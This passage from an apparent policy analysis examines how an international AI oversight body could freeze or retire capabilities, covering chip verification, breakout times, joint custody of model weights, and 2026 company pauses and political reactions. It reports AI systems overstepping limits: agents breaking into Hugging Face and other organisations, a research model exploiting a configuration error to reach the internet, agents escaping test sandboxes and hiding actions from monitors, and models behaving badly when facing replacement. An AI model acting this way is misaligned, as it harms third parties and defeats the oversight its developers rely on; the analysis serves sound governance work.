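An accord may also fail because its parts are carried out in the wrong order. In *Sequencing the Peace*, Joshi, Melander and Quinn (2017) studied the first election after each comprehensive peace agreement, using statistical models of how long peace lasts and data on how the parties carried out the agreements between 1989 and 2012. The election could help peace last if the parties had already put measures in place to accommodate their former enemies. If they had not, peace was much more likely to fail afterwards.

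An election is dangerous because it can suddenly give one side power over the other. Angola voted in 1992 while both the government and the UNITA rebels still had troops under arms. UNITA's leader rejected the result and returned to war. The following year, UNITA refused to start demobilising until 12,000 United Nations peacekeepers were in place.

These findings do not settle whether disarmament should come before entry, and former enemies who get on well may be both quicker to accommodate each other and less likely to fight again. But the findings suggest that an AI body should deliver promised protections before it makes any decision that could seriously disadvantage a member. For example, a developer might accept a majority vote on which models to retire if it already had guaranteed access to chips and a right of appeal.

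### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer that retires its best model worries about what its rivals will do with their advantage, much as the IRA and the unionists worried about each other. Both cases also call for inspectors whom each side trusts. Northern Ireland's inspectors came from Canada, Finland and the United States. They could work only by keeping details secret, which made their conclusions less convincing to the public. AI inspectors who see a company's code would also have to keep details secret, which would make their conclusions less convincing too.

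The IRA's know-how is a closer parallel to AI than its guns are, because a developer that deletes a model keeps the ability to make another. In per Concordiam's *How Peace Came to Northern Ireland*, a former IRA member says the group could always get more weapons. Disarmament was still worthwhile because unionists cared about it, even though it added less to the time the IRA would have needed to rearm than the size of the arsenal suggested.

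The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning could check the IRA's guns against an estimate of its arsenal. Inspectors could not do the same for a deleted AI model, because a model, unlike a gun, can be copied.

Rebels also risk more by disarming than a developer would by retiring an AI model. A government would still have its army, and most companies would still have other products and the protection of the law. Walter's figures may therefore make an AI agreement look harder to reach than it is, unless one side's lead in AI became large enough to threaten the other's survival.

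The parties in Northern Ireland were also under the authority of a state. Britain could suspend the shared government, grant amnesties by law and arrest people who broke the ceasefire. Companies are under a state's authority too, but the United States and China are not.

Delay was also tolerable in Northern Ireland. Eleven years passed between the first IRA ceasefire and the final act of disarmament, and one of the guns the commission received was a Bren, a type de Chastelain remembered from his boyhood in the 1950s. An AI body that admitted a developer on similar terms would need to freeze the developer's capabilities at entry, because even one year would otherwise give the developer time to build something far more dangerous than what it had promised to give up.

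## Whether an AI capability can be frozen or retired in a way others can check

AI inspectors could check a freeze on large training runs fairly well if developers let them into their data centres, because they could count chips much as Northern Ireland's inspectors counted guns. Retirement is much harder to check, because a hidden copy of the model may survive.

### Finding and counting the chips

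A check on training can be no more reliable than the count of chips that could be used for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might monitor each other, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Its simplest method needs no new technology. Each owner registers its chips, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample, and cameras then monitor the racks and doors so that nobody can remove chips unseen.

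They would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which hold no AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

This works best for chips that haven't been made yet, because companies have already sold millions without any central register. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total compute. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites, and a count like that can show that chips are missing but not where they went.

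An agreement with resident inspectors should stop more smuggling than the export controls those smugglers evaded. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier research temporarily under a scheme called Plan A. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC have customer records for the rest. The estimate comes from the plan's own designers, and nobody has yet tried to trace chips this way.

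The missing 1.5 percent of chips could still be enough to break a strict limit. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 percent is about 330,000. At the speed implied by *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 5,000 H100s working together could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, in just over two days. Inspectors who found 98.5 percent of the chips could therefore rule out a secret programme as big as those of today's leading developers, but they could not rule out an individual forbidden run.

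Chips may eventually report their own location. A server would send a chip a signal and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was less than 150 kilometres away. But each chip signs with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state.

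The table gives their estimates of how long each method would take to develop, counted from late 2024.

| Method | What it can show | Access required | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Who should have which chips | Owners' records | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the registered chips are there | Inspectors in the data centre | Under 1 year |
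| Joint watch on doors and perimeters | Whether chips enter or leave | Permanent checkpoints and cameras | Under 2 years |
| Timed signals | Roughly where a chip is | A network connection and a secure key | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | Whether someone has altered a chip | Physical access, at least briefly | 1–5 years |
| Satellite images | Whether someone is building a large site | None | Under 1 year |

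Two years later, the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A was still one to two years away, by the essay's estimate. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that compliance with rules on AI development can be checked, and cites a growing field of research and pilot projects. Amodo works on such technology, however, so it has an interest in that conclusion. These forecasts assume substantial funding, so an oversight body that opens in 2027 should expect to rely on people and cameras.

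### Telling training from use

Developers use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off, but switching off every chip would also end harmless uses. Inspectors therefore need a way to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one.

Inspectors could start from the developer's own records. The developer would log every job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and inspectors would re-run a random sample in a data centre that both sides trust. If 1 percent of the logged jobs are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The test misses any chip that the developer left out of the log, so it also requires an accurate count of the developer's chips. It also exposes code and weights, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons, and there is not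 yet a data centre that Washington and Beijing would both trust with them.

Limiting the connections between chips would avoid that exposure. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas chips that answer users mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. If a model has a trillion parameters, each correction takes one byte, and a pod can send ten megabytes a second, one full set of corrections would take about 28 hours to leave the pod. An ordinary run needs thousands of sets a day.

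Technicians could build such pods with slightly modified existing equipment, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, developers are learning to train with less communication. If they compressed the corrections a hundredfold, the 28 hours would shrink to 17 minutes. Tight limits also hinder permitted uses that involve images or video.

Electricity use is a weaker clue by itself, because a developer could disguise training by running it perhaps 20 percent slower. It becomes more useful if inspectors see the code once, record how much power an approved job draws, and then watch for departures from that pattern.

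A more ambitious idea is to put each chip in a sealed box with a second processor that monitors or restricts what the chip does. The box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers might develop this in one to two years and then need about another year to make the boxes and fit them to existing chips. Each side would have to believe that the other had not built in a secret way around the controls.

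The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common stage after pretraining, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work looks like ordinary use. If a freeze covered only pretraining, developers could keep improving their models this way, and inspectors who looked only for pretraining would miss this training.

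Restrictions on data centres would not cover AI built into drones and other mobile devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on such devices, especially weapons.

### Evidence from outside the building

Under a freeze-first rule, the other members must at first judge the freeze from outside. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction and the cooling and power equipment that roughly indicate its size, but not what its chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can even distinguish AI data centres from others, and think a search for secret sites might work only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

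An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so a site with 50,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts. The 5,000 chips that could break the draft treaty's limit in two days would draw 7 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary large factory. Power records can therefore reveal a project on the scale of a leading developer, but probably not the smallest violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests other sources, including suppliers' documents, news reports and social media. Once a state has agreed to inspection, inspectors could also check its building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. These checks become harder as developers learn to spread training over many small sites. If training could run on thousands of consumer devices, monitoring AI chips would no longer be enough.

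People may be easier to track than small data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI or make the chips for it, so a secret project would have to recruit from a group that others can watch. They expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim. A government can protect employees who report on their company and can compel executives to testify. This evidence is less dependable between states, because someone who exposed a secret state project might go to prison. Governments would also use their own spies. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help.

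Inspectors who arrive late could still check part of an earlier freeze if the developer prepared for it. Every day, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its log of computing jobs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. Six months later, inspectors could use these codes to confirm that nobody had rewritten the log, then re-run a sample of the jobs. Chip invoices and electricity bills would help them look for machines missing from the log. A freeze-first rule could make these records a condition of admission, though they would be much more convincing from a company with outside auditors than from a state that controls its own power company.

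### Why a compute limit does not hold capability still

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now will take 10²⁴/*r*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Years from now | FLOP needed if *r* = 3 | FLOP needed if *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
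| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

A capability at the draft treaty's upper limit today would need less than 10²² FLOP, and so no permission, in about 4.2 years at the threefold rate or about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could then train a model with that capability in about a week.

The threefold rate is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95 percent range was 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 each year. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than this range, so it is a pessimistic case, though it could become realistic if AI systems do more of the research. Both rates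 are rough guides here, because the study measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill might fall at a different rate. An effective ban on research into better algorithms would slow the decline.

An oversight body could lower the limit every year to compensate, but it would have to guess the rate. If it divided the limit by three each year when the true factor was six, the effective size of a run at the limit would double each year and be eight times as large after three years. If it guessed too high, it would forbid harmless work. Members that want to freeze a capability, and not just the size of training runs, will also need to test what the models can do.

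### Proving that a model has gone

A statement from IDAIS (2023), a series of international meetings on AI safety, called for red lines that would require immediately shutting down an AI system, "including all copies". Nobody has a reliable way to find all the copies. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Running the copy doesn't take much hardware either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have about 1.3 terabytes, just enough for such a model. The draft treaty lets owners keep that many chips without monitoring. One hidden copy on 16 chips couldn't support a large operation, but its owner would not have retired the capability. Chip inspections are therefore much better at catching secret training than secret use of an old model.

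Inspectors can establish that a particular machine does not hold a model by filling its memory with random data, which leaves no room for a model, and checking that the machine can return all of that data. But the test cannot rule out a copy elsewhere, such as on a hard drive in a safe. Work on removing training data from AI systems faces the same problem. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to remove chosen examples from a model and keep an auditable record, but acknowledges that clearing one store does not establish that backups, caches and other copies have been cleared too.

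A retirement rule would have to cover more than the final weights. Developers save checkpoints, which are versions of a model from different points in training, and can resume training from any of them. They also keep the optimizer state, a running record used to calculate the next changes to the weights. A company could delete the finished model, keep last month's checkpoint and lose only a month's work.

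*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, says countries might have to delete systems able to automate AI research and go back to weaker ones, and that verifying this "appears difficult". That wording seems too mild for a model that has been outside inspectors' control, because no later examination can prove that nobody copied the weights.

The problem is more manageable for models trained under inspection from the start. Scher and Thiergart see promise in keeping weights inside a data centre with strong security and close monitoring. If the weights have never left, inspectors who watch them being deleted have good reason to believe that no copies remain. This favours a join-then-retire rule for future models. Inspectors may arrive too late for existing models, as they did in South Africa.

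Even an honest developer may not know about every copy of a model's weights. A thief could have taken a copy, or a cloud provider's backup system could have saved one without anyone noticing. The developer could then truthfully swear that it had deleted every copy it knew of, even though the capability still existed.

A developer that has released the weights of a dangerous model could not satisfy a rule requiring it to retire the model's capabilities before joining. A government can order websites to stop offering the weights, but it can't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. The oversight body could permanently exclude the developer, or exempt it and ask for something it can still deliver. A promise not to release the next model's weights would be a good option, since others would notice if the developer broke it.

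### Removing only the dangerous skill

A developer might offer to remove one dangerous skill, such as help with biological weapons, and keep the rest of the model. It would lose much less this way than by deleting the whole model. But recent work generally finds that skills removed from a finished model often return after fairly little further training, which suggests that removal methods suppress skills more than they erase them. Leaving the relevant material out of the training data seems to be more durable, but the developer then has to train a new model.

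Members would also need to know that the altered model is the one in use. Cryptographers are developing ways to prove, without revealing a model's weights, that a developer has removed particular data from it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that there is not yet a way to verify that the developer has deployed the new version. Someone would have to check every later update too, in case the developer added the data back.

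The staff also remember which approaches failed, which could save a lot of time in a second attempt. They keep this knowledge even if an oversight body restricts what they work on.

### How long a return would take

Breakout time depends on what the owner gave up. The times below are rough and assume that it still has its staff and code.

| What the owner gave up | What it needs to regain the capability | Rough breakout time |
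|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new training run | Weeks to months, or none if it kept a copy |
| Use of its chips, with the weights kept | Power and a restart | Days |
| Weights and use of its chips | A restart and a new training run | Weeks to months |
| The chips themselves | New chips, plus a training run if the weights have gone too | Months if others will sell to it, years if not |

Deleting a model's weights delays its owner by less time each year, because an equivalent model can be trained faster. Suppose a model originally took 100 days to train. A year later, if algorithms have become three times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equivalent in about 33 days. Compute for frontier training has also roughly doubled every six months for the past decade, according to a brief by the United Nations (2025). If the owner's chips grew at that pace too, the run would take about eight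 days. Preparing data and testing the result would take additional time, but deleting weights without also limiting chips or research would soon lose most of its value.

The owner of idle chips could restart them in days, but inspectors or sensors on site would detect the restart at once. Members that can respond quickly may therefore accept a short breakout time, while members that would need months to agree on a response should ask for a longer one.

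Destroying chips delays a large project much longer. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt, though the fastest build so far took only about four months. An owner that destroyed its chips but kept the building would mainly need new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that factories would take over a year to replace a large part of the world's stock. A rich state might therefore rebuild sooner by buying before everyone else, while an isolated one might take much longer. However, an owner that kept its model weights could still run one copy on a handful of hidden chips.

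An existing model could also help a member regain a capability it had given up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that if the model can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute. An agreement that required members to destroy chips but let them keep their best research models might therefore delay a breakout less than it seemed to.

### Warning time shrinks during a freeze

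A freeze can become less secure even while everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

In a simplified version of the model, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months after the leader stops. *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and *u* is the speed of borrowing divided by the speed of the follower's own research, both measured when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is about 13 percent, catching up takes roughly 12 months.

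In the fuller model, both countries stop training new models but continue to install chips, doubling their compute every six months. So the longer a follower waits before cheating, the faster it can catch up.

| When the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| Start of the freeze | 12 |
| After one year | 8.6 |
| After two years | 5.7 |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would find it in time if it began at the start of the freeze, but too late if it began a year later. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. The top American companies may be closer to this second case.

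Gan then asks how long both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, they would do so for nearly 19 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring prevents an agreement altogether, while halving it extends the period to almost 32 months, still short of the five-year pause that Plan A calls for. In the same example, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it at the start, because cheating is then no better for it on average than complying. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a government that feared for its survival might find that risk intolerable.

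The payoffs in this model are invented, and Gan took the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the exact months shouldn't guide policy. The more convincing part is the mechanism, in which members that freeze training but keep stockpiling chips give each other less warning every year. A freeze meant to last should therefore also limit new chips or become easier to monitor over time.

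### How soon others match a retired capability

Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI models. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best models overall by about four months. These are averages across many abilities, and a particular dangerous skill might spread sooner or later. But if the four-month figure is roughly right, a company that acts alone in retiring its best model keeps the capability out of general circulation for only months.

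If the leading developer retired a capability, its followers might slow somewhat. In Gan's model, borrowed ideas account for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, and these run out when the leader stops. That share follows from his assumptions, and nobody has measured it directly. Rivals might also have collected a retired model's answers while it was in service and could still train on them.

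The few months before an open model of the same strength appears can be valuable if people use them. If a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, its owner could use that time to look for flaws in widely used programs and get them fixed. The owner needs the model for this work, which is one reason to oppose deleting it immediately.

### Keeping a model under joint lock

Old models can also serve as evidence after an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, when investigators may want to run the same model again to learn why it acted as it did. Researchers can use earlier models to study how a dangerous tendency developed, or to test whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also unreliable, so an oversight body might order a model deleted and later discover that it was harmless.

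In November 2025, Anthropic publicly promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users who value a particular model, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and concern that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. If that promise still holds when an oversight body opens, Anthropic could withdraw a model from service without breaking it, but a rule requiring deletion would force the company to break its promise or stay out.

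Sealed storage under joint custody could satisfy both sides better than deletion. The developer would encrypt its weights and divide the key among, say, five holders, such as the developer, its government, the oversight body and two neutral institutions. Unlocking the model would require at least three of them. A standard method encodes the key in a curve that any three of its points determine, and gives each holder one point. Two holders who combine their points learn nothing about the key, because infinitely many such curves pass through both points.

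Before sealing the model, inspectors would have to check that it was the one in service, because a developer could otherwise hand over a weaker model and keep its best. Inspectors could run the deposited weights in a secure environment and compare the answers with those of the model in service, but they would need access while that model was still running. That again favours letting the developer join first.

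Researchers could later use the model inside a guarded data centre with a very slow connection to the outside. At one megabit per second, which is fast enough for written answers, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days of continuous transmission to copy out. At one kilobit per second, it would take about 250 years. Custodians could notice and stop the copying long before it finished.

A developer that left the body or seized the storage site would have only encrypted files. If the other key holders refused to cooperate, it would have to train a replacement, so its breakout time would be the same as after deletion. Unlike deletion, custody can be reversed if enough key holders agree. However, several holders might collude, and a store of dangerous models would attract spies.

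Joint custody cannot solve the problem of hidden copies, but it weakens the motive for keeping one, because a developer that can apply to use its old model loses less by handing it over. A contract could bind a company and its custodians under national law. An arrangement between the United States and China would need some custodians in countries that neither could easily coerce, and each government would have to accept that it could not open its own models alone.

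Custody would also let members postpone the hardest decision, which is whether to delete a model. A developer could deposit its weights on the day it joined, and the body could decide after its inspectors had studied the model.

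## What AI companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paused or delayed work on AI models in 2026, although no joint body had asked them to, so companies will sometimes freeze a capability voluntarily. But most of these pauses followed trouble with the company's own models, and no company clearly paused because a rival had. Governments did less. The United States persuaded its leading developers to promise audits and agreed with China to hold talks, but neither step limits training.

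### Promises to stop

In May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set a threshold beyond which a risk is intolerable, test its models against it, and add safeguards to stay below it. If no safeguards are good enough, the developer promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

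The promise contains no exception for a developer whose rivals carry on. But it is easy to keep, because each developer picks its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Developers may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain why.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, but dropped the promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

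There is a reasonable argument for this change. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones continue and may soon have the most capable models. But if two developers are level and both adopt the new rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both would rather stop together than race. This could easily happen, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An oversight body would solve this problem by setting a freeze date for everyone.

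It is debatable whether the new policy breaks Anthropic's promise in Seoul. Anthropic could argue that it changed its approach openly, which the Seoul text allows. Critics could answer that the promise concerned the danger of a model, and that a competitor's progress doesn't make the model safer. Either way, Anthropic weakened a promise less than two years after Seoul, and no other signatory had the power to stop it. An oversight body that admitted developers in return for a promise to freeze later would need a way to enforce that promise.

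### Six pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

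In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (its own use of the models) on 1 October. Because the pause covered internal use as well as training, it came close to the strictest kind of freeze.

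Anthropic had accidents too. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. In the autumn, Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run.

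| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently the break-ins during its tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic; outside evaluators would know that their own work had stopped |
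| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | The launch of a Muse model | Unclear | The public could see that Meta had not launched it |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | The public could see whether OpenAI released it, but not whether staff used it |
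| Anthropic, autumn | Safety concerns | Its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and possibly its embedded evaluators |

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer, each had just learned that its own models had broken into other organisations' computers, so it had reason to stop whatever the other did. The overlap between the pauses is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity. The pauses are also weak evidence that a company would freeze a model it considered safe because an oversight body told it to.

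A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's September pause would also have had trouble knowing when it ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that stopped on the same day as OpenAI and waited for that announcement would have paused for about 33 days, three times as long as OpenAI. Companies can base a bargain on pauses this short only if someone reports starts and stops within a day or so.

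OpenAI also decided for itself when its defences were good enough. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Before resuming training, the company fixed the weaknesses the agents had used. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

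METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further problems in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October. If an oversight body required certain repairs before lifting a freeze, it would need evaluators to return and test them.

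The September pause had some benefits outside the company. During the tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that attackers could exploit to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security risk, but had not released a new version when OpenAI found the flaw. They have since released one. A short freeze can reduce danger for everyone if the developer uses the time to look for weaknesses.

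Some of these pauses set developers back much more than others. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trail the best models overall by about four months. If so, a leading developer that made no progress for 11 days would lose about 9 percent of its lead over open models, and one that made none for six weeks would lose about a third. Anthropic's autumn delay was therefore a greater sacrifice than OpenAI's September pause. However, Anthropic probably lost less than a third of its lead, because a company can continue its research and improve existing models while it delays a pretraining run.

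All six cases are closer to a freeze than to retirement. A company that shelves a release keeps the weights, and one that delays a training run has no new model to give up. The events of 2026 therefore provide very little evidence about whether developers would agree to delete a model, either before or after joining a joint oversight body.

### Releasing a model with a Critical rating

Critical is the highest level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cyber attacks. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, its first at this level, and began releasing the model two days later. *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) report that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities and that the public version refuses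 advanced cyber requests.

A join-and-keep rule would treat such a model the same way, except that here OpenAI set the limits itself. The release can also be consistent with the Seoul commitments, which allow a developer to release a dangerous model if safeguards keep the remaining risk below its threshold. Whether the release was prudent depends on how well those safeguards work, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in believing that they do.

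The wording of an entry condition could decide whether OpenAI joins. If the Standards Authority required applicants to retire any model with a Critical rating, OpenAI would have to delete its main product or stay out. If the rule covered only models that remained too dangerous after safeguards, OpenAI could join and keep Astra by persuading the other members that its safeguards were adequate. The first rule would also penalise OpenAI for publishing a rating that it could have softened.

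### How rival companies answered Amodei

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival companies publicly agreed the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which many reports still call xAI). Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

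Altman's pledge on inspection is the clearest example of reciprocity in 2026. A company that admits evaluators can keep training while they start work, so it falls behind only slightly if a rival breaks the same promise, whereas a company that stops training alone falls behind at once. This supports Amodei's decision to put evaluators first and limits later. However, Altman has only made a pledge, and he did not promise to match a halt.

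ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied the industry had no need for a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own delay. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, but that company also chooses when to end the delay and has no influence over a competitor that sees no problem with its own model.

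Senior staff at several leading developers had described the opposite worry in July, when they signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The later pauses suggest that developers can stop for a few weeks after an accident despite this pressure, though it may well prevent a longer stop.

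### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed, mainly through the essay and the public replies to it, to slow down, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money.

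To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that these public statements amount to an agreement, which may be difficult. None of the replies set a date, a limit or a way to check compliance. But a written rule that applicants must stop training before they join the Standards Authority would give the plaintiffs direct evidence of an agreement, which they now have to infer from the statements.

Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides by itself to slow down for safety. If courts accepted this distinction, companies could legally pause only by each stopping alone and hoping that others follow, which is the least stable way to pause according to bargaining theory. The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that leaving safety to private deals between powerful companies would be dangerous. That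 is a fair objection to a body without government oversight, but it is also a reason for the government to supervise such a body.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman answered that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Both could be right about different steps. Each company can hire outside evaluators without an agreement with its competitors, but companies have to talk to each other before they can set a common limit on training.

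### What Washington and Beijing think of slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's call the day after it appeared. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Tom's Hardware quotes him calling the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX".

Trump's tone had softened by November. In *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers "to continue at the frontier". A government that holds this view would have reason to object if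 an American company chose to freeze its capabilities to join an oversight body.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her statement shows that a freeze has some support in Congress, but not how much.

China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. When asked about the American executives on 14 September, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him as calling for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". That call fits poorly with a freeze, but he did not rule one out.

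Chinese state newspapers were more specific and objected mainly to the terms. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China Daily compared his proposal to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". These papers are not the ministry, and they had an interest in making an American proposal look unfair, but their complaint is a reasonable objection to an entry condition. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. If China accepted a freeze while those restrictions continued, it would give up progress and get no chips in return.

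China's security services see a danger in AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Such a system could consist entirely of domestic rules, so the call is only modest evidence that China would accept international ones.

### The White House Accord

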